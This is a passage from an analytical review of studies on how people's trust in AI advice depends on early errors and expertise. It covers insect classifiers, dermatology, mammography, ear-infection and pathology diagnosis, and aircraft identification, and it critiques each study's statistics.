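The logs from this study also allow a partial test of withdrawn attention. Order had no significant effect on the number of searches per rule or on the time taken. Students who had given up on the tool after a bad start should have searched less or finished sooner, so those who saw the weaknesses first seem to have kept using it while paying less attention to its explanations. The task required them to search the videos, however, so the result may not hold for a tool that people are free to ignore.

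Freel and colleagues, who showed people 14 images with at most one false alarm, found a tiny effect in the opposite direction. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.11 when the error came first and 3.01 when it came last, whereas an unbiased observer would end with the same trust in both cases. The effect of timing depended mostly on how serious the error was, which 117 other people had judged before the main experiment. Average trust was 2.72 after a severe false alarm on the last image and 3.35 after a mild one.

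The significant differences appeared only among participants who imagined themselves as military operators. Those playing social media moderators often forgave a severe first error once the classifier began labelling images correctly. Military participants more often remained wary, and one wrote that getting all the other images right "doesn't mean anything". This participant had no expertise but a strong sense of the harm a mistake could do, and reacted much like the expert who found the insect errors scandalous. This suggests that how serious an early error seems affects whether its effect on trust lasts, and that expertise is one of several things that can make an error seem serious.

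Freel and colleagues did not establish that a severe error damages trust more at the end than at the start. Their list of significant differences between pairs of conditions does not include that comparison, and each of the 16 conditions had only about 23 people. Earlier studies of robots have had conflicting results. Freel and colleagues cite one in which failures at the end of a task hurt trust most, and another, by Rossi and colleagues, in which severe errors at the beginning did more damage than those at the end.

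The Dalhousie experiment on withdrawn attention was much longer. Its 98 participants, most of them from the university's psychology participant pool, judged whether a briefly shown pattern of squares was mostly blue or mostly orange. The colours were split 51 to 49, so the task was hard. An automated aid recommended an answer before each pattern appeared. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for 53 participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the other 45, changing by ten percentage points every 50 trials. Participants rated their trust in the aid after every ten trials.

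As in the insect experiment, the aid was right equally often for both groups, in 75% of the 300 trials. An observer who knew the right answers would have raised their estimate of its accuracy from about 50% to 75% in the rising group and lowered it from about 100% to 75% in the falling group. Instead, trust declined in both groups, and in the rising group it kept declining even after the aid had become perfect.

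Trust did not recover, but the participants had little chance to notice that the aid had improved. Nobody told them whether they or the aid had been right, and the patterns were too difficult for them to be sure. The entomologists, by contrast, could recognise many of the correct labels themselves. Trust may also have declined over the long, tedious session for reasons unrelated to the bad start, since it fell in the other group too.

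Two follow-up experiments changed the procedure and got different results. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), 80 online workers recorded an answer before they saw the aid's recommendation. This time trust did not change significantly in either group, and it did not differ between the groups. But people tended to switch to the aid's answer more often as the aid improved and less often as it got worse (F = 6.21 for the interaction, p < 0.001).

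People may have switched to the aid's answer more often without realising that the aid had improved. A perfect aid contradicts only wrong answers, which people are probably less sure of, while an aid that is right half the time also often contradicts answers they have good reason to keep. Holland and colleagues suspect that giving an answer first may also have changed how people saw the advice.

They also note that, in the original experiment, people with more confidence in their own ability changed their trust more as the aid's reliability changed. This loosely parallels the insect experiment, where only the experts' trust changed, not the novices'. People who believe they know the answer can check the machine's answer against their own. However, self-confidence is not the same as knowledge, and nobody in the Dalhousie experiments had special training.

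In the other follow-up, *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) told 80 online workers the right answer after every trial, which the earlier participants had not been told. The group that began with a reliable aid trusted it more than the other group trusted theirs throughout the experiment, even though the first group's aid got steadily worse while the other's improved. Neither group's trust followed the changes in reliability.

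Of these results, this one is closest to the lasting first impression in the insect experiment, and it occurred in people without expertise, who could see the aid's errors because the researchers pointed them out. It therefore supports the idea that early errors matter to anyone who can recognise them, and that experts differ from novices mainly because they recognise more of them. It is also evidence against the idea that feedback alone can correct a bad start.

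Holland and Neyedli report the difference between the groups as F(1,452) = 28.131, but a comparison of two groups totalling 80 people would normally have about 78 degrees of freedom, not 452. They seem to have treated repeated ratings from the same person as independent data, which makes a difference look more certain than it is.

### When trust recovers

Early research on automation gave more hopeful results. In 1992, Lee and Moray found that trust rose steadily while people used an automated system that was 75% to 80% efficient, dropped when a fault occurred and recovered soon afterwards. They modelled trust at each moment as depending on its previous level, how well the task was going and whether a fault had just happened. In this model, the effect of any single fault fades as long as the system keeps working.

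Lee and Moray's system differed from the insect classifier in the timing and number of its errors. Their participants had already seen the system succeed when each fault occurred, while the errors-first experts saw 21 failures before a single success. The correct-first experts had also seen successes first and still lost trust when the errors came, but their session ended before they could regain it. Lee and Moray's finding therefore does not contradict the experts' behaviour. Nobody has tested whether experts regain trust after an isolated fault in a system they have come to trust.

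The Dalhousie researchers found a similar contrast in a second experiment. When an aid's reliability started at 70%, a level people might find useful, and rose to 100%, their trust rose too. Participants in Tolmeijer and colleagues' housing-search study, who could check each suggestion themselves, also regained their trust after a faulty first session. These results suggest that a poor start is easier to repair when the system was never useless or when its later successes are easy to see.

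Outside a laboratory, people can stop using a system, as in the algorithm aversion that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey demonstrated in 2015. Participants in the insect, cooking and Dalhousie experiments had to continue to the end of the session, so they could see whether the system improved. A professional who abandons a tool in the first week never sees its later answers, and may hold a reasonable early judgement long after it has stopped being true.

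Even an unbiased user would need to see many correct answers to offset early errors. Suppose an expert sees a new tool get its first three cases wrong. By the unbiased formula, the tool would then need 35 correct answers in a row to raise the estimate of its accuracy to 0.9. If the expert counts each error three times, the tool would need 89.

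## Why novices accept wrong answers

The imaginary observer who judged the insect classifier without bias also recognised every wrong label. A novice misses many of them, and an error that nobody notices looks the same as a right answer. If a system is right with probability a, and a user notices a share d of its errors, then the accuracy the user sees is:

apparent accuracy = a + (1 − a)(1 − d)

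The first term is the share of answers that are right, and the second is the share that are wrong but that the user takes to be right. For the insect classifier, a was 0.475. A user who notices 90% of its errors would judge it to be about 53% accurate (0.475 + 0.525 × 0.1), while a user who notices only 20% would judge it to be about 90% accurate. These values of d are illustrative, because Nourani and colleagues do not report how many wrong labels each group noticed.

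The same reasoning explains why the order of the errors hardly matters to someone who cannot recognize them. The table applies Laplace's rule to the labels as each user perceives them and averages the estimates over the eight points where participants rated their trust.

| Share of errors noticed | Apparent accuracy over 40 labels | Average estimate, correct labels first | Average estimate, errors first | Gap |
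|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 48% | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| 90% | 53% | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| 20% | 90% | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0% | 100% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 |

The gap between the two orders is proportional to the share of errors noticed. An experiment with 28 novices in each order could easily fail to detect a gap of 0.11. Missed errors may therefore explain both the novices' high trust and their indifference to order.

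However, the formula assumes that users count every answer they can't fault as right. A cautious novice could instead judge the classifier only on the insects she knows. If it does equally well on familiar and unfamiliar insects, she will put its accuracy at about 48%, as an unbiased expert would. So missing knowledge leads to high trust only in users who assume that the answers they can't fault are right.

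Unnoticed errors distort trust less when a system is more accurate. If a system is 95% accurate, a user who notices 20% of its errors perceives 99% accuracy, and a user who notices 90% perceives 95.5%. The first user's trust is very close to the system's true accuracy, but she still accepts four out of five errors.

### Other reasons to accept a wrong answer

People also accept wrong answers that they could have questioned. A user with little confidence in her own judgement may assume she is wrong when the AI disagrees with her. A user who wants to save effort may not check an answer, even when checking would reveal the error. This is probably why participants in the annotation experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work. A user may also dismiss her doubts after reading a persuasive explanation.

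Researchers can't tell these causes apart by how often people accept wrong answers, because all of them raise that rate. They would have to change one factor at a time and look for other signs.

| Cause | What should reduce acceptance of wrong answers | Another sign of this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected errors | Teaching users to recognise the errors | Users are equally confident in the system's right and wrong answers |
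| Low confidence in one's own judgement | Showing users that their own answers are good | Users give up correct first answers, whether the adviser is an AI or a person |
| Saving effort | Making checks quicker, or rewarding accuracy | Users make few checks and answer fast |
| Persuasive explanations | Removing the explanation and keeping the answer | Wrong answers do more damage with an explanation than without one |

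None of the studies discussed here ran all of these tests, but a recent one tested explanations directly.

### Skin diagnosis by lay people and physicians

In August 2026, *Nature Medicine* published two experiments on diagnosing skin disease with AI. In an MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that non-experts trusted a language model's explanations whether they were right or wrong. Zewe also reports that clinicians caught the AI's errors and did best when they saw only its prediction. The study's preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), supports the claim about non-experts better than the claims about clinicians.

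The first experiment had 623 lay participants. After a short lesson on recognising melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, they judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. They diagnosed every image twice, once with the AI's answer in view and once without it. The AI was right about ten of the 12. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four forms of advice. One group saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. The other three groups also saw either a heat map of the image regions behind the prediction, a set of similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can process images.

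AI advice raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by about 11 percentage points. For melanomas, it rose by half a point, which was not significant. The effect of the advice depended much more on whether the AI was right. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Form of advice | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
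|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations made wrong advice more harmful, but lay people still lost 14.6 points when a wrong prediction came with no explanation, about two thirds of the loss with a written one. Persuasive language therefore can't be the main reason they accepted wrong answers.

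The evidence that written explanations add to the harm of wrong advice is also modest. Xu and colleagues found no significant difference between written explanations and bare predictions when they looked at right advice alone or wrong advice alone. They found a significant effect only when they analyzed the two together. Whether the AI was right affected people's accuracy more when they read an explanation than when they saw only a prediction (p = 0.035).

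Written explanations still gave lay people the best average result, because the AI was usually right. If the gains and losses in the table stayed the same at other accuracies, written explanations would beat predictions alone for any AI that was right more than about 58% of the time. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would therefore choose written explanations, even though they did the most damage when the AI was wrong.

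The researchers' method probably made the explanations more misleading. They sent GPT-4V each image with the AI's diagnosis and asked it to explain that diagnosis, so it justified wrong answers too. They also told it to follow the same checklist of warning signs that participants had just learned. In one case, the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the explanation cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves. A participant who checked the picture might well have agreed, while someone with more training would know that harmless moles can be lopsided too.

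An explanation's form seemed to matter more than its quality. Three dermatologists rated how correct the explanations were and how well they supported a diagnosis. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, lay people gained 9 to 12 points more from a written explanation than from similar images or a heat map. This is good evidence that fluent text persuades people, although GPT-4V is an old model and results may differ with newer ones.

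### Whether the physicians resisted the errors

The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task. They had to name up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of conditions such as Lyme disease and atopic dermatitis. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Without it, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct in 11.5% of cases, and AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points.

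Wrong advice changed the physicians' accuracy by about two points at most, and none of the changes was significant. The physicians were right in only about one case out of nine, so they had very little accuracy to lose, and the result may not be the sign of resilience that Xu and colleagues take it to be. A physician who dropped her own wrong diagnosis for a different wrong one from the AI would have been misled without becoming any less accurate. The lay participants started at about 70%, so their accuracy fell every time they gave up a correct answer.

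The claim that physicians did best with the prediction alone is also weak. Predictions alone improved their first diagnosis by 25.8 points and written explanations by 17.7, but the difference was not significant. When the researchers gave credit for a correct answer anywhere among the three diagnoses, heat maps did slightly better than predictions alone.

A better comparison comes from 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study from the lead author's department at Columbia University (DBMI), reports that the students deferred noticeably more to wrong advice. The preprint measures this as the share of "deferential" participants, those who got none of the images right on which the AI was wrong. After adjustment for other differences, that share was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians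 (p = 0.037).

This measure does not distinguish deference from ignorance. A student who had never heard of a disease would misidentify an image of it with or without the AI, but would still count as deferential. The same problem affects the study's finding that deferential lay participants were less accurate without the AI than the rest (65.8% compared with 72.5%). Each lay participant saw only two images on which the AI was wrong, and a weaker participant was more likely to get both wrong even without the AI's influence.

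### How blind the trust was

The lay participants did not trust the AI blindly. If they had, they would have copied all its answers and been right 83% of the time, rather than 76%. On the images where the AI was wrong, their accuracy would have fallen to zero. Even if they had been right about only half of those images on their own, a loss of 21 points would have left them with more than half of their correct answers.

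Novices also had good reason to move toward the AI's answer, because the AI was right more often than they were and most of them had no better way to settle a disagreement. Those who answered before seeing the advice knew when the AI disagreed with them, but they often could not tell which answer was wrong.

A randomised trial published in *JAMA Dermatology* also gives some reason to doubt that people simply copy the answers they are shown. Lutton (2026) reports in *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses* that people who searched the web identified 7.9% of skin conditions correctly, compared with 22.8% for those who saw an AI's predictions. A third group saw predictions from panels of dermatologists through the same kind of interface and identified 36.2% correctly. Many people in this group must have chosen something other than the answer they were given,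 unless the dermatologists were wrong about most of the images or offered several possibilities at once.

### West Point cadets and the general public

The novices in both the skin and insect experiments had little training in the subject. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared two groups that differed in other ways. The first were 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's officer academy, who took part in 2025. The second were 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or younger with some university education, who had taken part in the same experiment in 2022.

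Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft with feedback, then judged ten more under time pressure. After most of these judgements, they received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants also read either that the adviser had been extensively tested or that it was still being tested. The main analysis covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check it against the picture.

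| | General public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. The counts make this doubtful. If the advice was right about half the time, the public rejected it in 718 of the roughly 800 rounds in which it was correct, or about 90%. The cadets' figures imply nearly the same rate. Such a high rate is hard to believe for an easy task, and the count probably includes everyone who had nothing to change because their first answer was already right. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

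The difference in accepting wrong advice is more credible. It may be larger than it looks, because only people who start with the right answer can switch to a wrong one. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, barely better than chance. If each group's first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as its practice answers, members of the public gave up a correct answer in about 35% of the cases where the AI contradicted it, and cadets in about 10%. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that members of the public usually kept a correct answer when the AI contradicted it, even though they were close to guessing.

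The public also treated AI and human advisers nearly alike, changing their answer in 12.1% of rounds after advice from an AI and in 11.1% after advice from a human. A table in the same paper gives overall rates about twice as high, so the comparison is more reliable than the rates themselves. Low confidence in their own judgement fits these results better than a special faith in machines, since it would make people yield to any adviser. A special faith in machines should have produced a larger difference.

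But the public ignored how well the adviser had been tested, which is useful information for people who can't tell whether an answer is right. They switched about as often when the adviser was still in testing as when it had been tested extensively, while cadets switched nearly twice as often for the well-tested adviser. Testing did make a significant difference in the full international sample of 9,000 adults of all ages and levels of education, so this weakness may not be typical of the public as a whole.

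It is unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that their military education and AI training helped. In a statistical model of the rounds with wrong advice, being in the West Point group predicted fewer errors, but practice accuracy and knowledge of AI did not. However, five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The groups also differed in nationality and share of men, and the cadets took part three years later, so they had had more time to get used to AI tools.

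### Knowing about AI and knowing the subject

The data from the public come from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a 2024 study in which Horowitz and Kahn gave the aircraft task to the 9,000 adults. They found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those with a little more were the most prone to automation bias. The bias levelled off among people with the strongest background in AI. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overrate their competence.

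The study's index of AI background measured exposure more than understanding. Experience with AI tools and familiarity with the topic each counted for two fifths of the score, and a two-question quiz counted for one fifth. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both quiz questions correctly, so the study provides little evidence about how AI specialists behave. The curve may also explain why knowledge of AI showed no effect in the later comparison with the cadets. That analysis tested for a steady rise or fall, which would miss a pattern that rises and then flattens or falls.

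Knowledge of AI and knowledge of the subject help in different ways. A person who knows that image classifiers make confident mistakes has a reason not to accept their answers when she is unsure, but she still can't tell which butterfly has the wrong name, whereas an entomologist can even if she knows nothing about classifiers. In the formula, subject knowledge raises d, while knowledge of AI changes how a person treats the answers she can't judge. Most of the novices in the insect experiment studied computing and still overestimated the classifier, so their knowledge of computers evidently did not make up for what they did not know about insects.

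### A disposition or a lack of means to check

Most of the evidence suggests that novices trust a faulty system because they can't check it. In the cooking study and in Holland and Neyedli's experiment, early errors also affected people without special training who could see the errors. If these people had a lasting tendency to trust machines, a bad first impression should not have affected them.

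However, being able to check an answer doesn't always stop people from accepting a wrong one. Skitka's students had accurate gauges and still followed the aid most of the time when the two disagreed, and the young people in the aircraft experiment ignored what they read about the adviser's testing. Novices must also tend to give a system the benefit of the doubt, or they would treat an answer they can't judge as uncertain instead of right. But this tendency varies with experience of AI, and it isn't limited to novices, since Skitka's students knew how to read the gauges.

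A more direct test would teach half of a group of novices to recognise the 40 insects before they see the classifier. If missing knowledge is the cause, the trained novices should trust the classifier less than the untrained ones do, and react to the order of its errors as the entomologists did. If both groups trusted it equally, that would suggest novices have a disposition to trust it.

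## How professionals respond to right and wrong advice

If novices accept wrong answers mainly because they can't check them, professionals should resist wrong advice in their own field, and the most experienced should resist it best. Arnold and colleagues' 1998 theory of technology dominance similarly predicts that people with little experience of a task rely too much on an automated aid. Studies of doctors partly support this, as more experienced doctors usually follow wrong advice less often, but in most studies they still follow a good deal of it.

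### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

Radiologists grade mammograms with the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS). Category 1 means the scan shows nothing abnormal, and category 2 means a harmless finding. A finding in category 3 is probably harmless and usually leads to an early repeat scan. A finding in category 4 is suspicious enough for a biopsy, and one in category 5 is very likely cancer. A mistake of one category can therefore lead to a needless biopsy or delay a cancer diagnosis.

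In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with the help of a purported AI system. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists good reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes below come from a 2023 press release by the Radiological Society of North America, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. The very experienced readers had worked for more than 15 years on average.

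| Experience | Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still chose the wrong category more than half the time. The moderately experienced radiologists did only slightly better than the inexperienced ones. The evidence that experience protects against wrong suggestions therefore comes largely from the five very experienced radiologists, and one unusual person in that group could have changed its average a lot.

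The fall from about 80% to 20% also overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because it is measured against accuracy with right suggestions. Nobody graded the mammograms unaided, but if inexperienced radiologists would have got 60% right on their own, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 points, and the other 20 points of the gap came from right suggestions helping them. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder than the rest. Even when the suggestion was correct, each group chose a different category almost one time in five, so the right category was often open to dispute.

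Dratsch and colleagues also scored how strongly readers followed suggestions that were too high. The average score was 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced ones and 1.2 for very experienced ones, and the inexperienced group differed significantly from both others. Readers who resist suggestions that are too high may still follow ones that are too low, which are more dangerous because they can hide a cancer rather than lead to unnecessary tests.

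### Ear infections and a fictitious AI

A study can measure the effect of wrong advice by recording people's answers before and after they see it. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) asked 259 Swedish medical students and primary care doctors to diagnose 21 photographs of eardrums. Each showed a normal ear, an acute infection or fluid behind the eardrum without acute infection. Participants saw each photograph for 30 seconds. They then diagnosed the same photographs again in a new order, this time with probabilities that supposedly came from an AI. One of the researchers had made up the probabilities, which favoured the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for three.

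Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%. On the three photographs with wrong advice, it fell from 41% to 25%. To measure automation bias, the researchers took the cases in which a participant was right at first and the AI was wrong, and compared how often the participant gave up the right answer with how often they kept it:

automation-bias ratio = right answers given up / right answers kept = 174 / 148 ≈ 1.2

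A ratio of 1 means that people gave up half of their right answers. The ratio was 1.4 for medical students and 0.9 for doctors with at least 11 years of experience, which means that those doctors gave up about 47% of their right answers. Hedman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that wrong suggestions did not mislead the most experienced doctors, because they treat values above 1 as a sign that the AI misled people. These doctors' accuracy on the three photographs fell from 56% to 36%, a slightly larger drop in percentage points than the students' fall from 35% to 17%, though the doctors lost a smaller share of the right answers they started with.

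The researchers calculated a similar ratio for cases where the participant was wrong at first and the AI was right. Converting both ratios into percentages shows how well each group told good advice from bad. The percentages are approximate because the published ratios are rounded.

| Group | Participants | Gave up a right answer after wrong advice | Corrected a wrong answer after right advice |
|---|---|---|---|
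| Medical students | 73 | 58% | 48% |
| Up to 5 years of experience | 78 | 55% | 50% |
| 6 to 10 years | 74 | 52% | 57% |
| 11 years or more | 34 | 47% | 60% |

Students were more likely to change their answers to match the AI's when it was wrong than when it was right. Doctors with at least six years of experience showed the opposite pattern, most strongly in the most experienced group. Experience seems to have made these doctors more selective without making them more trusting or more suspicious. But the improvement was modest, since the most experienced doctors still gave up nearly half of their right answers when the AI was wrong and left about two fifths of their errors uncorrected when it was right.

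Some of these changes would have happened without the AI. Participants switched from a right first answer to a wrong one 9% of the time even when the AI agreed with them, compared with 54% when it disagreed, so the advice probably caused most of the switches. But the three photographs with wrong advice were unusually hard. Participants were less confident about them even before they saw the AI's answer, and people who are unsure have more reason to follow advice. With only three such photographs, the study can't show how experienced doctors would respond to wrong advice on an easy case.

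Participants had no information about the AI's accuracy and had not watched it get a series of easy cases right. So professionals can follow bad advice without first seeing a run of correct answers like the one at the start of the mammography experiment.

### Errors that trainees could see

Doctors with much less experience resisted wrong advice better in a simulation. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 radiology residents, who are doctors training as radiologists, on 15 invented breast cases. ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote the cases, and two radiologists checked and corrected them. Each case described the patient and the scan findings in words and gave an AI estimate of cancer risk. There were two versions of each case, and each resident saw only one. The estimate fitted the findings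 in one version and was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points in the other, where a written interpretation repeated the error.

Half of the residents were in their first three years of training. The other half were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging. All chose a BI-RADS category and recommended what to do next.

| Measure | Early residents, AI right | Early residents, AI wrong | Advanced residents, AI right | Advanced residents, AI wrong |
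|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct BI-RADS group | 57.3% | 38.7% | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Correct next step | 77.3% | 45.3% | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Wrong estimates hardly affected the advanced residents. Early residents did worst on cancer cases, where their correct recommendations fell from 92% to 48%. After adjustment for case type, advanced residents' odds of adopting the AI's error were about a tenth of early residents' odds.

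Seniority can't explain the difference between the two studies, because the advanced residents had years less experience than the very experienced radiologists in the mammography study, who gave the wrong category to more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. A more likely reason is that the residents read descriptions and the radiologists read images. If a report describes an irregular mass with spiky edges and the AI puts the risk at 15%, anyone who has learned what those words imply can see the contradiction. A radiologist reading a mammogram must first decide what the image shows, and the AI's suggestion can influence that decision too.

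The residents' ratings of the AI support this explanation. On a scale from 1 to 5, advanced residents gave the right estimates a median confidence of 5 and the wrong ones 1. Early residents gave 4 and 3, so they distinguished less between right and wrong estimates. The published results of the insect experiment don't include this comparison. In the breast cases, people who knew the subject better noticed more of the errors and followed fewer of them.

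The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only ten residents. Early residents also struggled to classify cancers even when the AI's estimate was right, putting only 44% in the correct BI-RADS group. Some of their errors when the AI was wrong may well have come from this lack of skill rather than from automation bias. The study can't show how many, because it had no cases without an AI estimate.

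### Anchoring among pathologists

A pathologist who estimates that 30% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells would not find an AI's estimate of 40% obviously wrong. Rosbach and colleagues used this estimation task to separate automation bias from anchoring. Their 28 participants first made the estimates alone.

To measure automation bias, the researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that a sample needs for direct DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, a pathologist who had been right alone was wrong when the AI was also wrong. In another 29, correct AI advice moved a pathologist from wrong to right. At this threshold, the AI's influence did slightly more harm than good, even though the pathologists' estimates were closer to the true percentages on average when they had its help.

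To measure anchoring, the researchers modelled the final estimate as a weighted combination of the pathologist's first estimate and the AI's prediction. The first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction 0.44. Pathologists moved toward the AI's prediction even when it was inaccurate, though less than when it was accurate.

A pathologist can end up on the wrong side of the 25% threshold without adopting the AI's answer. Suppose a sample contains 20% tumour cells and the pathologist's first estimate is right, but the AI predicts 40%. Leaving aside the model's constant, the final estimate would be 0.55 × 20 + 0.44 × 40, or about 29%. The pathologist has moved less than halfway towards the AI's answer but has still crossed the threshold. In studies with a few fixed answers, many accepted errors could likewise begin as partial shifts that the studies can't record.

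Half of the estimates had a ten-second countdown. With the countdown, the weight given to the AI's advice rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Automation bias was equally frequent, with 19 cases out of 280 in each condition, but the final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it.

More experienced pathologists relied on the AI only moderately less. Average reliance was 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, and reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience. The predicted difference between pathologists with less than five years of experience and those with more than 15 is therefore 0.18. Only two of the 28 participants were in the lowest band, so the study provides little evidence about beginners.

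### Planted errors in written advice

Doctors might find it easier to question a language model's written diagnosis than a number, because they can compare the reasoning with the case. Qazi and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI and judging its output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors, chosen at random, received the original recommendations, while the rest received versions with deliberate errors in three cases.

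Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and their leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases. Doctors given some flawed recommendations scored 73.3%, and their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases. If the whole difference in diagnostic accuracy came from the three cases with flawed advice, the second group still diagnosed about 62% of those cases correctly. Viewing the advice was optional, and about 70% of each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

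Like the mammography study, this one compared good advice with bad advice and had no group without advice. Part of the 14-point gap in leading diagnoses comes from help that the group given bad advice did not get, so the whole gap should not be attributed to automation bias. The study also doesn't show that the course on AI was useless, because every participant had taken it.

Earlier evidence from general practitioners comes closer to measuring the harm. Micocci and colleagues (2021), in *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, asked 50 general practitioners about skin lesions before and after showing them a fictitious AI's opinion. When the AI was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and correct treatment plans by 29, yet the doctors became slightly more confident in their decisions. Skin lesions are only a small part of general practice, and dermatologists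 might have rejected the wrong advice more often.

### Physicians who kept trusting a wrong AI

The entomologists in the insect experiment lost trust when they saw errors, but most of the 223 physicians in two other experiments kept going along with an AI as contrary evidence accumulated. In these experiments, reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), each physician treated 60 imaginary patients who had an invented disease, Lyndsay syndrome. The AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

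The patients' labels did not affect their chance of recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. After the last patient, physicians rated how well the drug worked for each group from 0 to 100. The right answer was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | First experiment (105 physicians) | Second experiment (118 physicians) |
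|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

Vinas and colleagues asked physicians to rate the AI's reliability only in the first experiment. The average rating was 3.65 out of 5, between neutral and somewhat reliable. Physicians who rated the AI as more reliable, or who had a more favourable attitude to AI in general, were not significantly more likely to treat patients according to its labels.

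The physicians had far less chance to see the AI's errors than the entomologists did. One patient's outcome could not show that a sensitivity label was wrong, because how well a patient responds to a drug does not fully determine whether they recover. Physicians could detect the error only by keeping track of recovery rates themselves over 60 patients.

The physicians' own decisions also made the AI's labels look right. In the first experiment, the average physician gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 patients labeled "highly sensitive" and 17 of the 30 others. At the programmed recovery rates, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would recover. This would seem to confirm the AI's prediction, but the difference arose only because more patients in the first group had received an effective drug.

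To discover the error, a physician had to compare recovery rates between the two groups using only the patients who got the drug. Even this comparison gave weak evidence, because with 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, chance alone would produce a gap of at least ten percentage points about half the time. A careful physician could reasonably finish the session unsure whether the AI was wrong.

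But the physicians' ratings in the second experiment are harder to excuse. They treated about 35 patients and left about 25 untreated, and the same share of treated and untreated patients recovered. This was enough evidence to suspect that the drug did little, yet they rated it well above zero for both groups. They may have judged it by how many treated patients recovered and ignored the untreated ones. Their ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70, which was also the percentage of treated patients who recovered.

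People mistake recoveries for the effect of a treatment even without AI, because of a general weakness in causal reasoning. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2025 with anonymous internet users, who were also shown patients with false labels. The AI determined which group looked more responsive, but the belief that a useless drug worked was probably largely a separate mistake.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have deferred for good reason. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have strong grounds not to, and participants probably assumed that someone had validated the AI. Despite their medical training, they were also novices with Lyndsay syndrome, which the researchers had invented, so they had no knowledge of the disease to check the label against.

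### When professionals reject good advice

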